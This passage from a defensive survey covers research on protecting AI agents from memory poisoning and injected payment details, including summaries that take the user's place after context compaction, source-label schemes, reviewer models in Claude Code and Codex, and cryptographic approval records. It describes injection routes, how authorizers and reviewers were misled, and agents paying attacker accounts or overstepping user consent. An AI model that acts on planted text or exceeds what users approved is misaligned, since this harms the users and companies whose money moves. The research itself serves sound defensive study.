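Ouyang and Hou's main test used three memory attacks, all of which succeeded without a defense. Signatures alone stopped the attack in which an unregistered writer planted the entry, but not the two in which the agent itself had written the harmful memory. MemLineage stopped all three. Because each result comes from a fixed, scripted run, the comparison shows what each mechanism can detect but doesn't estimate real attack rates.

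The tests with live models were small. An agent summarized an outside vendor's document in one session and recalled the summary in the next. Without a defense, GPT-5.3-Codex made the unauthorized call in 5 of 20 trials, and GPT-5.4 mini made it in 2 of 10. Neither model made the call with MemLineage, although the confidence intervals for the true rates extend to 16 and 28 percent, respectively. A third model, GPT-5.2, never attempted the call, even without a defense.

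Ouyang and Hou also ran six AgentDojo banking cases with an agent set up to trust workflow records in tool output. All six attacks succeeded without a defense and with signatures alone, and none succeeded with MemLineage. Refusing the bad calls let the agent complete two of the six original tasks, and repairing them raised this to four. The correct payment details for the repairs came from the benchmark's answers, which stood in for an authenticated source such as a bank's invoice records. A company would need such a source to repair payments this way.

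MemLineage also has gaps that an attacker could exploit. It treats an entry as trusted and allows the action if the entry does not list its untrusted parent or if the parent's estimated influence falls below a threshold. With a threshold of 0.3, it allowed the action when the parent was weighted 0.2 and refused it when the parent was weighted 0.5. In the scripted tests, stricter settings closed these gaps by refusing sensitive actions based on a memory with no recorded parents and by counting every listed untrusted parent.

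### Labels assigned by a model

PPMF and MemLineage need a platform that records sources as memories are written. Zhan and colleagues tested whether a model could work out the source labels afterwards, while the original conversation was still available. AuthMem-Bench labels a claim "authorized" if the user stated or endorsed it, "attested" if the assistant asserted it, and "unendorsed" if it came from a tool result.

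The first test added the correct label to the ready-made memories described earlier. When a memory's wording did not mention the source, the label reduced prohibited actions from 50.3 to 5.8 percent, and also naming the source in the wording reduced them to 2.7 percent. Authorized actions rose slightly, from 49.4 to 53.9 percent. Unlike a general warning, the label identified which memories the models could act on.

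In the end-to-end test, Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote the memories. A second model, Qwen3.7-Max, then read the conversation and chose the message that most directly established each memory. Ordinary code, rather than Qwen3.7-Max, labeled each memory according to whether that message came from the user, the assistant or a tool. Gemini 3.1 Pro later received the labeled memories with the new task.

| Test set | Labels | Unauthorized actions | Authorized tasks completed |
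|---|---|---|---|
| All 350 pairs | None | 16.9% (59) | 39.7% (139) |
| All 350 pairs | Assigned | 0.0% (0) | 40.0% (140) |
| 70 held-out pairs | None | 14.3% (10) | 28.6% (20) |
| 70 held-out pairs | Assigned | 0.0% (0) | 28.6% (20) |

The held-out pairs were not used to choose the models. Task success was low even without labels, partly because Gemini 3.1 Pro had stored only 256 of the 350 claims that users made themselves, and labels cannot restore a claim that the model did not store. The rate of zero is also less certain than 350 pairs would suggest, because they come from only 50 conversations. Its 95 percent confidence interval reaches 7.1 percent.

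The assigned labels matched those of a separate reference model for 98.7 percent of 4,453 memories. Twenty-six labels were too permissive, all of them on memories that did not come from users. That is 0.6 percent of all the memories, but 2.9 percent of the 898 that did not come from users. None of these errors led to a prohibited action in this test, but anyone running a payment system would have to expect that some eventually would. In an attack, the model that picks the source message would also be reading the attacker's text.

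Enforcement also depended entirely on the acting model, which saw the label and had to obey it, and models differ in how well they do this. When the memory's wording did not mention the source, GPT-5.4 mini took the prohibited action in 33.1 percent of cases despite a correct label. A company could use a model to label old memories that have no recorded source, but code should still decide whether a label permits a payment.

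### When the rule blocks legitimate work

The least-authority rule becomes impractical when one untrusted document lowers the labels of nearby memories. Zhan and colleagues tested a version that gave every memory the lowest label in its conversation. In the end-to-end test, the agent took no unauthorized actions, but it also completed no authorized tasks.

Ouyang and Hou compared this broad approach with rules for individual values. They wrote 13 cases in which a legitimate action had both trusted and untrusted material in its context, such as a bill next to an injected note. The broad approach, which refuses every action with untrusted material in its context, completed none of the 13. Checking each value separately completed nine and still blocked every value the attacker had supplied.

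For invoice 1183, the broad rule would block the payment because the agent had opened Norwell's email, even if the purchasing staff had approved Norwell and the manager had approved the invoice. Under the narrower rule, the decision depends on where the payee, the amount and each authorization fact came from. This rule takes more preparation because somebody has to decide, for every sensitive tool, which sources may supply each value.

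MemLineage's strict settings can also block legitimate actions. In one harmless test, the user directly stored an instruction to send an email, and the agent later tried to act on it. The strict rule refused the action because the instruction came straight from the user and so had no parent entry. Ouyang and Hou suggest linking such reminders to an explicit trusted parent or requiring a new confirmation.

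### When a confirmation may raise a label

Some low-trust claims are correct, and a user may want the agent to act on them. In PPMF, only an event recorded by the platform, such as a click in a confirmation window, can raise a claim's level. The event must apply to the same user, target, risk class and scope as the action. Xu and colleagues tested 42 cases in which outside text contained fake confirmation marks, and PPMF ignored the marks. In 50 other cases where an action lacked enough support, PPMF refused the first attempt and allowed the action after one genuine confirmation for the same target.

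Under Zhan and colleagues' policy, the user must state or explicitly endorse the complete claim, and merely mentioning it is not enough. If the employee asks the agent to pay Norwell and an email supplies the bank account, the request supports the choice of payee but not the account number. The agent should show the employee the number and ask whether to use it.

A genuine confirmation should raise a claim only as far as the person's own authority goes, but PPMF's single "user-confirmed" level does not capture this limit. Unless the company adds a rule about who may confirm what, the employee's click could satisfy a check meant to require the manager's confirmation. Xu and colleagues leave the risk of misleading requests to be handled by user authentication and the design of the confirmation window.

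### What a correct source label leaves open

A source label establishes where a statement came from, but an authorization fact can have the right source and still not apply:

- **Scope.** The manager really did approve invoice 1182. If the agent stores this as "The manager approved the Norwell invoice", the correct label could help invoice 1183 through.
- **Expiry.** The purchasing staff may have approved Norwell until the end of June. In July, the memory still has a trustworthy source.
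- **Revocation.** A withdrawn permission still has a genuine source, which is why outdated permissions could also pass the source filter that Cerruti and colleagues tested.

PPMF's formal rule lets a confirmation carry an expiry date, an amount limit or a permitted range of values, but the tests treated confirmation as yes or no. A stored expiry date would handle a known deadline, but it would not show that the purchasing staff had withdrawn their approval this morning, because that decision changes the supplier register and leaves the old memory and its label unchanged.

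Ranking sources on a single scale also conflicts with the way companies divide authority. PPMF ranks a statement that the employee has confirmed above the output of a trusted tool. For the supplier's classification, the order should be reversed, but moving the register to the top of the scale would let it stand in for a manager's approval. MemLineage instead lists the permitted sources for each value, which is closer to what Abadi and colleagues mean by "controls". A company could write similar lists for each authorization fact.

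## Keeping the user's own words when a session is summarized

When a session becomes too long for the model's input, many agent programs replace the earlier turns with a summary written by a model but labeled as a message from the user. A safeguard that bases the agent's permissions on the user's messages will then treat the summary as the user's request. If the summary repeats an account number from a supplier's email, the user can appear to have asked for a payment to that account.

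### Permissions derived from a request

A company cannot write a rule in advance for every task. An agent answering a question about spending needs no payment tool, while an agent paying the rent needs one that can pay only a single recipient. The request-derived authorizer described earlier takes these limits from the user's request.

In *Progent* (2025), developers can write general rules, and a model adds rules for the current request. If the employee asks to send 8,400 euros to Norwell's account ending in 4417, the policy can permit one payment with exactly those values. Progent checks only the values that a rule mentions, so a rule that fixes the amount but not the recipient allows a payment of that amount to anyone.

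*DRIFT* (2025) has a model turn the user's request into an expected sequence of tool calls and a checklist for the calls' parameter values. A second model judges any departure from the sequence. A third component finds and removes instructions in memory that conflict with the request.

Both systems must identify which words are the user's. Progent reads them from a fixed position that Fei and colleagues call the request slot, which holds the latest user message when a request arrives. Whatever text is in this slot determines what the agent may do.

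Progent can also revise its policy after a tool returns a result. *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) warns that hostile text in the result may loosen the restrictions. Fei and colleagues observed this without any summary involved. In 8 of 80 sessions, a policy update added a payment to an account that appeared only in an attacker's document.

Progent's own integrations derive the policy once per session. In a test with two tasks per session, the agent completed the second task in only 7 of 60 sessions under this approach, compared with 41 of 60 when each request got a new policy. The researchers therefore derived a policy for each request, and their results on summaries depend on that choice. A later summary can't change a policy fixed at the first request, but such a policy is of little use for a long session.

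### How a summary takes the user's place

Context compaction usually starts automatically. In an example from OpenAI's developer guide *Compaction*, it starts at 200,000 tokens. In the agents that Fei and colleagues studied, the program inserts the summary as a user message, and the agent continues from there. When the next request arrives, the authorizer reads the request slot, which may now hold the words of the compactor, the model that wrote the summary.

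Claude Code works this way, as does OpenAI's coding agent Codex when it compacts on the user's machine. The researchers found the same placement in the code of eight other products, including Gemini CLI, OpenHands and LangChain. In all 1,108 automatic compactions they recorded, 100 in Claude Code and 1,008 in Codex, the summary became the latest user message. They set low limits to make compaction happen often, but those limits don't affect where the program puts the summary.

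In one of their examples, a user asks a banking agent how much they spent in March, and one of the transactions contains a planted instruction to pay an attacker. Progent refuses the transfer because the question requires no payment. The compactor then lists the blocked transfer as unfinished work in its summary. The authorizer derives a new policy from that summary, and Progent enforces it correctly, even though the one transfer it permits is to the attacker's account.

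This can also happen without an attacker. Fei and colleagues cite a Codex user's bug report that a session summary presented the assistant's own plan as something the user had authorized.

To isolate the cause, the researchers varied what Progent read while keeping the earlier conversation the same. The user's next message only asked the agent to continue. They counted how often the new policy gained permissions and how often it named the attacker's account.

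| What the authorizer received | New permissions | Attacker's account named |
|---|---|---|
| The request to continue | 0 of 30 | 0 of 30 |
| The user's original request, restated | 5 of 30 | 0 of 30 |
| The summary in the request slot | 21 of 30 | 16 of 30 |
| The request to continue, with the summary as a tool result | 0 of 28 | 0 of 28 |

The summary changed the policy only when it was put in the user's position. That placement expanded the permissions, and the attacker's planted text determined who benefited. After that text was removed from 16 of the summaries, 9 policies still had new permissions, but none named the attacker.

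In a larger test of 100 combinations of task and injection, attacks succeeded after compaction in 31 cases with Progent and 33 without it. Progent had blocked these injections before compaction. The agent and the compactor were both GPT-4o-mini, a small model from 2024, so the result is weak evidence of how newer compactors behave.

### The rent-payment test

Newer models did better with planted instructions. GPT-5.4 mini and GPT-5.5 flagged the attacker's text in 219 of the 220 summaries that kept the account number. To see what happens when there is no instruction to flag, Fei and colleagues set up a session about rent:

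1. The user gives the landlord's account number and asks what a notice says.
2. The notice, which the attacker wrote, states a different account number as ordinary data.
3. The program compacts the session, using the compaction prompt from either Claude Code or Codex.
4. The user asks the agent to pay this month's rent.

The authorizer should permit a payment only to the account the user gave. The table shows how often its policy would also have allowed a payment to the account in the notice.

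| Source of the policy | GPT-4o writes the policy | GPT-5.5 writes the policy |
|---|---|---|
| The summary | 290 of 320 (91%) | 189 of 320 (59%) |
| The user's own messages | 0 of 80 | 0 of 80 |

The summaries listed the notice's account next to the user's, usually without a warning, and the policy generators often accepted both. A better generator made this error less often, but still in most cases. Careless summarizing wasn't the cause, since, as the text-only bound implies, a plausible account number doesn't show whether a forger wrote it.

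An agent can act on such a policy. GPT-5.4 mini continued 80 of these sessions and paid the notice's account in 33. The researchers also tested a bare account number in live Claude Code sessions and generated Progent's policy from Claude Code's summary. The policy allowed the rent to go to the notice's account in four of five sessions. Claude Code doesn't use Progent, so this small test shows how Claude Code's summaries would affect such an authorizer, not whether Claude Code itself would make the payment.

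### Why hiding the account or moving the summary is not enough

An obvious repair is to keep account numbers out of the summary. The policy generator would then have to guess the attacker's account in order to name it. Let *ℓ* be the maximum length of the policy in characters, and let *h* measure how hard the account number is to guess, so that any single guess is right with probability at most 2<sup>−*h*</sup>. A policy of *ℓ* characters contains at most *ℓ*² different strings, so

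Pr(the policy names the account) ≤ *ℓ*² × 2<sup>−*h*</sup>.

For a policy of 2,000 characters and an account number of 16 random digits, this probability is at most 4 in 10 billion. In the tests, the compactors dropped the attacker's identifier from 918 of 1,472 summaries, and none of the resulting policies contained it, which is consistent with the bound.

However, a policy can allow a payment to an account without naming it. Even when the compaction prompt was designed to suppress identifiers, 41 percent of banking policies allowed the attacker's transfer, mostly because they didn't restrict the recipient. The researchers then ran an agent under 80 policies that allowed the attacker's call even though the summary had dropped the account number. The agent completed the call in 26 cases, each time after rereading the planted text and finding the number there.

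Moving the summary out of the request slot causes a different problem. The authorizer then receives only the latest message, such as the request to pay the rent, but not the earlier message with the landlord's account. In the rent-payment test, no policy derived from the latest message alone restricted who could be paid.

Warnings in the summary help only partly. Adding one sentence that flagged the account as a possible injection reduced the share of cases in which the policy named it from 61 percent to 39 percent. The wording of each product's summarization prompt also matters a great deal. Summaries made with Gemini CLI's prompt recorded the transfer as blocked, and 3 of the 20 that kept the account led to a policy that named it. Summaries made with OpenHands' prompt listed the transfer as pending work, and 9 of the 11 that kept the account led to such a policy. A developer who rewrites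 a summarization prompt to make the agent more persistent could therefore alter what the agent is allowed to do without changing the authorizer.

### The witnessed-request gate

Fei and colleagues propose that the agent still read the summary, but that the authorizer read only the user's original messages. Their witnessed-request gate preserves those messages with message authentication codes (MACs). A MAC is a short tag computed from a text and a secret key, so changing the text invalidates the tag, and nobody can produce a valid new one without the key.

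The process has four steps:

1. **Tag each message at arrival.** The program numbers the user's message and computes a tag, called a witness, over the session's identifier, the message number, the source and the exact text. It can do the same for the output of tools that the company has designated as trusted.
2. **Copy the messages at compaction.** A trusted component called the packager copies every tagged message word for word, in order, and computes another tag over the whole list. A model may summarize everything else for the agent.
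3. **Verify before writing a policy.** The gate checks the individual tags, the tag on the list and the number of messages. If everything matches, it passes only the tagged text to the policy generator.
4. **Fail closed.** If any check fails, the authorizer installs an empty policy, which permits no tool calls.

In symbols, the witness for message *i* and the tag for the list at compaction number *b* are

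*w*<sub>*i*</sub> = MAC(session, *i*, source, text),

*σ* = MAC(session, *b*, *m*, *R*),

where *m* is the number of tagged messages so far and *R* is the ordered list of messages with their witnesses. The two tags use separate keys, which the agent's tools must not be able to read.

A tag on each message isn't enough, because an attacker might misuse genuine messages. Suppose the employee tells the agent to pay Norwell and later to hold the payment. The table shows what each check prevents.

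| Check | What it prevents | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Valid witness on every message | Forged messages | Someone adds a message to the session file that appears to come from the employee and names another account |
| Tag on the list, with messages numbered 1 to *m* in order | Repeated or reordered messages | The instruction to pay moves after the instruction to hold |
| *m* equals the number of witnesses issued so far | Missing messages | The instruction to hold disappears |
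| Current session and an unused compaction number | Reuse of an old list | A complete list from before the employee's change of mind returns |

The researchers prove that removing any of the first three mechanisms lets an attack past the other two. If all checks are in place and the keys, the counters and the user's input channel are secure, the policy generator receives either all the tagged messages in order or nothing. An attacker who corrupts the records can therefore stop the agent's work but cannot choose what the policy permits.

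This meets the earlier requirement for a verdict as far as the user's request is concerned. The tagged messages are part of the trusted records *R*, and the summary is part of the retrievable text *C*, which never reaches the policy generator. The instruction that Summer Yue's email agent lost would have survived compaction, but a model would still have had to turn it into the right policy.

### What the gate tests found

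The researchers replayed 40 attacked sessions from AgentDojo with different combinations of inputs. The last row shows the session without compaction.

| Policy derived from | Agent reads | Attacks completed | User tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summary | Summary as a user message | 7 | 9 |
| Latest message only | Summary as a tool result | 0 | 18 |
| Gate | Summary as a user message | 0 | 13 |
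| Gate | Summary as a tool result | 0 | 19 |
| Gate | User's messages only | 1 | 26 |
| User's request | Full conversation | 2 | 27 |

No attack succeeded through the gate while the agent read a summary. One succeeded when the agent worked from the user's messages alone, but it had also succeeded without compaction. Several policies derived through the gate would have allowed the attacker's call, because the user's request had not specified the recipient.

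The gate only slightly reduced the number of completed tasks. An agent that read only the user's messages finished 26 tasks, one fewer than with the full conversation, and 22 after a second compaction. The gate did slightly better here than simply moving the summary, with 19 tasks against 18 and no attacks in either case. The rent-payment test separates the two designs more clearly because the later request depends on an account the user gave earlier. In that test, the gate blocked all 34 of the agent's attempts to pay the account in the notice.

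The researchers also attacked the gate directly in eight ways, including replaying, reordering and leaving out messages. They ran each attack on 76 banking transcripts. In all 608 trials, the policy generator received either exactly the user's messages or nothing. A version of the gate that didn't count the messages accepted an incomplete list in all 76 transcripts. The checks took less than half a millisecond per request.

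A simpler filter passes on every user message except those marked as summaries. In the 40 replayed sessions, it gave the policy generator the same text as the gate did. It failed only when records passed through a file that the agent could edit, because it then accepted replayed and spliced messages. A company therefore needs MACs if it reloads the user's messages from an ordinary session file, but not if it keeps them in a store the agent cannot write to.

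These tests used recorded sessions and a research implementation. Fei and colleagues have not yet built the gate into a commercial agent. They say it still needs testing in long sessions, in sessions that read back memory from earlier ones, and in systems with several agents.

### Values that the user leaves to a document

The gate protects what users say, but users often refer to something they didn't write. If the employee tells the agent to pay Norwell at the account shown on the invoice, the gate can prove that the employee wrote that sentence, but not that the account is Norwell's. The text-only bound still applies to the account number until the system authenticates its source.

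The gate can include trusted tool output, but the company has to decide which fields of each tool's output to trust, because some tools, such as a mailbox tool, also return text written by outsiders. Text that the user pastes into a message counts as the user's own, so an employee who pastes in a false account number from an email gives it a valid tag.

An authentic request doesn't establish any of the facts in the invoice rule either, so a policy derived from the request should only narrow what the company's own rules allow.

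### What deployed reviewers read

Claude Code and Codex can each have a second model review a proposed action instead of asking the user. The reviewer compares the action with the conversation rather than with a list of permissions derived in advance, so its decision depends on which parts of the conversation it receives.

| Material | Claude Code's auto mode | Codex's Auto-review |
|---|---|---|
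| User's messages | Yes | Yes |
| Proposed action and earlier tool calls | Yes | Yes, where relevant |
| Agent's messages to the user | No | Yes |
| Tool output | No | Yes, where relevant |
| Agent's hidden reasoning | No | No |

The Codex column follows OpenAI's *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026). The reviewer can also run read-only checks to fill gaps, though it rarely does. Access to tool output lets it check where a value came from, but also exposes it to text that outsiders wrote. The paper reports that the reviewer correctly refused 99.3 percent of synthetic prompt-injection cases in three attack categories. Testers still misled it into approving commands that the user had not approved.

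OpenAI has changed how this reviewer, called Guardian in the code, handles compaction. *Codex CLI v0.153.0-alpha.5 & alpha.6* (Vaughan, 2026) describes an update that keeps Guardian's evidence through compaction and restarts, and removes it if the user rolls the session back past the compaction. Vaughan therefore considers Guardian's approval state reliable for the whole session. This was premature, since OpenAI made a further change on October 15, 2026, so that Guardian attributes summaries to the assistant instead of the user.

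To test Guardian before and after the October change, Fei and colleagues rewrote a saved summary to present the attacker's payment as the user's request. The earlier version approved 5 of 33 calls, and the later one approved none. With the original summaries, both versions approved 2 of 33 calls in a task where the user had told the agent to follow a landlord's notice. Correctly attributing the summary could not establish whether the notice was genuine.

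Claude Code's classifier receives less. According to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, the program removes the agent's own messages so that the agent cannot argue for an action, and removes tool output to keep injected text from reaching the classifier. Including the removed material also lowered performance on Anthropic's test set of overeager actions. Without that material, however, the classifier can't tell whether the agent found a job number in a database or made it up.

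The classifier also receives some facts from the program rather than from the agent's account of them. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes checks on whether a code repository is public or private and whether a command would discard unsaved changes. The classifier reads the project's CLAUDE.md instruction file as well, according to Anthropic's configuration guide, but ignores auto mode settings stored in the project folder, because a downloaded project could use them to add its own permissions. The instruction file deserves similar caution, because the agent can edit it.

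When one agent delegates work to another, the assignment also arrives as a user message the user didn't write, so everything in it looks authorized. Anthropic therefore runs the classifier when the agent delegates, while the classifier can still compare the assignment with what the user asked for. Fei and colleagues did not test whether a compaction summary can mislead this classifier.

A test that Anthropic commissioned from Trajectory Labs compared auto mode with Auto-review, but it doesn't isolate the effect of the reviewers' inputs because the two products also used different agents. None of 720 injection attempts succeeded against any of three Claude models in auto mode, while 5.83 percent succeeded against GPT-5.6 Sol with Auto-review. Anthropic reports that 0.09 percent of attacks succeeded against its models without auto mode, compared with 19.03 percent against GPT-5.6 Sol with full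 access. Most of the gap therefore existed before either reviewer checked an action.

The reviewer must also decide what authentic user messages permit. Anthropic tested the classifier on 52 real actions in which an agent had gone too far, and it let 17 percent through. In those cases, it usually recognized the danger but misjudged whether the user had consented. For example, one user had asked the agent to clean up a proposed code change without mentioning that this could overwrite the project's history. In other cases, the user had approved a similar action earlier, and the classifier accepted that approval for the new one.

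## Approvals tied to one exact action

People often approve things in a single word, so a genuine approval can omit details that an enforcement point must check. Suppose the purchasing staff have reviewed and approved Norwell, and invoice 1183 lacks only the manager's approval. The manager replies "approved" in the email thread, from an account that the company has authenticated. The company knows who wrote the reply, but it contains no amount or bank account, and by now the thread may mention two of each. The reply also doesn't specify whether another agent could use the approval, whether the same agent could use it twice, or whether it will still be valid next spring. An approval record specifies these details when the manager decides, so nobody has to interpret the reply later.

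### The fields of an approval record

An approval record is a stored, verifiable statement that a named person approved a specified action. Payment rules and protocols already use the fields in the record below, in different combinations.

| Field | Entry for invoice 1183 | What it rules out |
|---|---|---|
| Approver | The manager's account | An approval by somebody else |
| Requester and agent | The employee's account and the accounts agent's identifier | Use for another employee or by another agent |
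| Tool | The payment tool | Use with another tool, such as one that edits supplier details |
| Canonical arguments | Every value in the call, in a fixed format, including invoice number 1183 | Any change to the call |
| Amount | 840,000 cents, in euros | A different sum or currency |
| Recipient | Norwell, with the full number of the account ending in 4417 | A different payee or account |
| Expiry | 18:00 on the day of approval | A late payment |
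| Single-use number | A random number that the approval service issues only once | A second payment |
| Signature or server-side entry | The approval service's signature, or a row in its database | A forged or edited record |

The approval service copies the amount and the recipient from the arguments so that the manager can read them easily.

"Canonical" means that the same payment always produces exactly the same text. Without a fixed format, one program might write the amount as 8,400.00 euros and another as 840,000 cents, and a comparison could reject a correct payment or accept a wrong one. AP2's *Payment Mandate*, part of the specification for an open agent-payment protocol, is inconsistent about units. It defines the limits of an amount range in whole cents, but one of its examples gives a maximum of 100.50. Another example gives a maximum of 20000, which is 200 dollars by the definition,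 but a program that followed the first example's format would read it as 20,000 dollars.

The service can compress the canonical call into a fingerprint with a hash function, for which nobody can feasibly find two texts with the same result. For a proposed call *a*, including the tool's name, let

*d* = *H*(canon(*a*)),

where canon(*a*) is the call in canonical form and *H* is the hash function. The service then signs the fingerprint together with the other fields:

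*σ* = Sign(approver, requester, agent, *d*, *n*, *e*),

where *n* is the single-use number and *e* the expiry time. If anyone changes a digit of the account number, *d* changes and no longer matches the signed record.

As with the user's messages, a company doesn't need the signature if it keeps the record in a database that the agent cannot write to. A signature is useful when the record has to pass through the agent or when another organization, such as a bank, has to verify it. But it cannot prevent a second payment, because a copied record still has a valid signature. A server still has to keep track of which numbers the agent has used.

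### Verification before the payment

When the agent proposes the payment, the enforcement point takes seven steps. It refuses the call if any of the first six fails or cannot finish.

1. **Put the call into canonical form.** A missing value or an unknown field is a failure.
2. **Check that the record is genuine.** The code verifies the signature or reads the entry from the approval service, and confirms that the approver has authority over this invoice.
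3. **Compare the parties.** The requester and the agent must match the record.
4. **Compare the action.** The fingerprint of the proposed call must equal the one in the record.
5. **Check the time.** The record must not have expired, and the manager must not have withdrawn it.
6. **Claim the single-use number.** In one indivisible database operation, the code marks the number as used, provided that it was unused until then.
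7. **Run the call.** The code sends the payment service the canonical call it has just compared, without asking the model to write it again.

In the notation used earlier, the approval condition for call *a* at time *t* is true if and only if

the record is genuine, the parties match, *d* = *H*(canon(*a*)), *t* < *e*, and *n* is unused.

The claim comes after the comparisons so that a mistaken call does not use up the manager's approval. It has to be indivisible because otherwise two copies of the same call could both find the number unused and go through.

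Suppose the manager approves at 10:00. The table shows what happens to four proposals.

| Proposed payment | Result | Deciding field |
|---|---|---|
| 10:10, to a different account that the agent found in an email | Refused at step 4 | Recipient, within the canonical arguments |
| 10:20, exactly as approved | Allowed | All fields match |
| 11:00, the same payment again | Refused at step 6 | Single-use number |
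| 9:00 the next morning, if the agent had not paid at 10:20 | Refused at step 5 | Expiry |

If the connection to the payment service breaks after step 6, the money may or may not have moved. The program should first check that number with the payment service, because releasing the number and trying again could pay Norwell twice. A bank transfer may also have a later execution date, so the company has to decide whether the expiry applies to placing the order or to moving the money.

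The number also can't prevent a second payment if the manager forgets and approves invoice 1183 again next week, because the new record has a new number and passes every step. The policy therefore needs a separate condition that the company has not already paid the invoice.

### Precedents in payment rules and protocols

EU payment law already ties an approval to the transaction it is for. *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2018/389* (2018) governs strong customer authentication, by which a bank or other payment provider confirms the payer's identity. Article 5 adds a requirement called dynamic linking. The payer must know the amount and the payee, and the authentication code must be specific to both. The European Banking Authority explains that the code the provider accepts must also match the original amount and the payee the payer agreed to. A code for paying Norwell 8,400 euros therefore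 can't authorize a payment of 9,400 euros or a payment to somebody else.

The regulation doesn't prescribe a technology. Its fourth recital (Official Journal of the European Union, 2018) lists one-time passwords and digital signatures as possible bases for the codes. According to the EBA, the code doesn't have to come from the payer's own device.

OAuth, a standard through which users let one program act for them at another service, traditionally grants broad permissions such as read access to a profile. *OAuth 2.0 Rich Authorization Requests* (RFC 9396; Lodderstedt, Richer and Campbell, 2023) lets the program request narrower permission by sending a structured description of what it wants to do. In the standard's payment example, the description contains the amount, the currency, the payee's name and account number, and a reference. The authorization server shows these details to the user,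 asks for consent and attaches them to the access token, the credential that the program presents to the payment service. The server must refuse a description with an unknown type, an unknown field or a missing required field.

RFC 9396 has no standard method for deciding whether an earlier approval covers a new request, because the meaning of a field depends on the service. Permission to write may include permission to read in one service but not in another. Lodderstedt and colleagues advise against relying on simple comparison in most cases. The record for invoice 1183 requires the approved call and the proposed call to be identical, so the code never has to judge whether one includes the other.

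AP2, the Agent Payments Protocol, applies these ideas to agents that shop for a user. The FIDO Alliance, an industry body for authentication standards, says that Google has donated the protocol to it and that version 0.2 adds payments made while the user is absent. The specification, *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)*, calls approvals "mandates". When the user is present, the shopping agent assembles the order and the merchant signs it. A screen called a "trusted surface" then shows the user the final order and payment and obtains a signature. The payment mandate contains the payee, the amount, the payment instrument and a hash of the merchant's signed order, so it authorizes payment for that order only.

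When the user is absent, the agent works from an "open" mandate, in which the user has approved limits instead of final values. In an example from AP2's *Agent Payments Protocol Documentation*, a user asks the agent to buy a pair of shoes once the price falls below 100 dollars. The agent later fills in the final values and signs a "closed" mandate with its own key. Ordinary code at the merchant and the payment provider checks the closed mandate against every limit. Under AP2's *Agent Authorization*, a limit counts as violated if the code does not recognize it. The merchant can also return an error that brings the user back to approve the exact purchase.

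AP2's rule against double spending is weaker. The shopping agent must not present another open mandate until it receives a receipt rejecting the previous one. But the specification also describes the agent as a potential attacker, so a payment provider should keep its own record of the mandates it has accepted rather than depend on the agent to follow the rule.

| Precedent | What the approval is tied to | What invoice 1183 would still need |
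|---|---|---|
| Dynamic linking | Amount and payee | The invoice number, since another Norwell invoice could be for the same amount |
| RFC 9396, payment example | Amount, currency, payee's name and account, reference | A check that the token, valid for an hour in the example, starts only one payment |
| AP2, user present | Payee, amount, payment instrument, one signed order | Norwell's bank account, because the payee field holds only an identifier, a name and an optional website |
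| AP2, user absent | Limits on payees, amounts, dates or repeated use | The manager's approval of the final values |

### Approvals that agents keep

Many agents offer to remember an approval so that they don't have to ask again. *When Consent Outlives Context* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) examined how eight coding agents do this. The researchers traced each approval through the agent's source code to where the agent later uses it, then confirmed the result by replaying actions with one detail changed at a time.

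| Agent | What it stores | What a later action has to match |
|---|---|---|
| Codex | A rule that allows | The beginning of the command |
| Gemini CLI | A rule that allows | The command's name |
| Goose | A rule that allows | The tool's name |
| OpenCode | A rule that allows, kept for one project | The exact command |
| Cline | A configuration setting | The kind of capability |
| Continue | A configuration setting | The policy for the tool |
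| OpenHands | An approval within one conversation | No reusable rule |
| Aider | A rule that denies | The same prompt |

A stored approval can be much broader than the one the user gave. If a Gemini CLI user approves a change to one file's permissions and lets the agent remember the approval, the stored rule contains only the command name, chmod. The agent can then change other files' permissions without asking. Codex stores the beginning of the command, but not the task, the project or the user's reason for approving it. The rule also applies in later sessions and other projects.

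To find out how quickly such rules add up, Zhang and colleagues took actions that would require approval in a fresh installation. They measured what share of them each agent would run without asking after a number of ordinary command-line tasks:

- **Goose** would run all of them after a single task, because approving a tool once covers every later use of it.
- **Gemini CLI** would run 12 percent after one task, 44 percent after two and 84 percent after 64.
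- **Codex and OpenCode** would run 12 and 11 percent, respectively, after 64 tasks.

Codex and OpenCode had almost equal results, although OpenCode's matching is stricter in theory. The results also depend partly on how much a user's later work resembles their earlier work, so the figures could differ for someone who runs the same few commands every day.

If a manager approved invoice 1183, an accounts agent that stored approvals as Goose does would record only "the payment tool is allowed" and none of what the manager had looked at.

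### One action, one task or a standing rule

An approval can last for a single action, for a task or until somebody withdraws it.

| Duration | Example for the accounts agent | When it asks a person | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| One action | Invoice 1183, once | At every payment | A busy manager may stop reading |
| One task | The invoices listed for Friday's payment run | Once per run | The program has to know which actions belong to the task and when it ends |
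| Standing | The office rent, monthly, up to a fixed amount | Once, at the start | The circumstances can change while the approval stays the same |

Zhang and colleagues found that attacks through planted text succeeded more often when an agent had kept approvals from earlier, legitimate work. They then used 508 simulated cases, each following 64 earlier tasks, to compare ways of limiting the retained approvals. The table shows the range of results across the four models for which retained approvals made a clear difference.

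| What the agent keeps from earlier approvals | Attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|
| The tool | 11.4–35.1% |
| The tool and a group of recipients or resources, such as one email domain | 1.6–11.6% |
| The tool and the exact recipient or resource | 1.2–3.9% |
| Nothing; Progent sets limits for the current task | 0–0.9% |
| Nothing; the approval covers only the current task | 0% |
| Nothing; the agent asks again for anything the task doesn't already cover | 0% |

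Narrower matching removed most of the problem, but the "exact" match in this test did not include the amount. An approval to pay one bank account would cover a later payment of any size to the same account. Even if the match included the amount, the agent could reuse the approval to make the identical payment again. The record for invoice 1183 therefore needs the single-use number as well as the exact values.

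The zero for approvals limited to the current task is due in large part to the test design. In every case, the injected action was outside what the user's task required, so an approval for that task could not have covered it. A harder case would be an invoice that belongs in Friday's payment run but lists the wrong bank account. If the manager had approved only "this week's invoices", the agent could pay that account within the approved task.

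Zhang and colleagues point out that a standing approval can also fail because of the information it leaves out. Suppose the manager lets the agent pay Norwell's monthly invoices, and the stored rule identifies Norwell by its supplier number. If the account behind that number changes, the rule still matches but the money goes elsewhere. Zhang and colleagues recommend storing the details that gave the action its meaning, checking them at each use, and asking again if they have changed. Norwell's standing approval should therefore include the account number. They do not specify which details an agent would have to store for each kind of tool.

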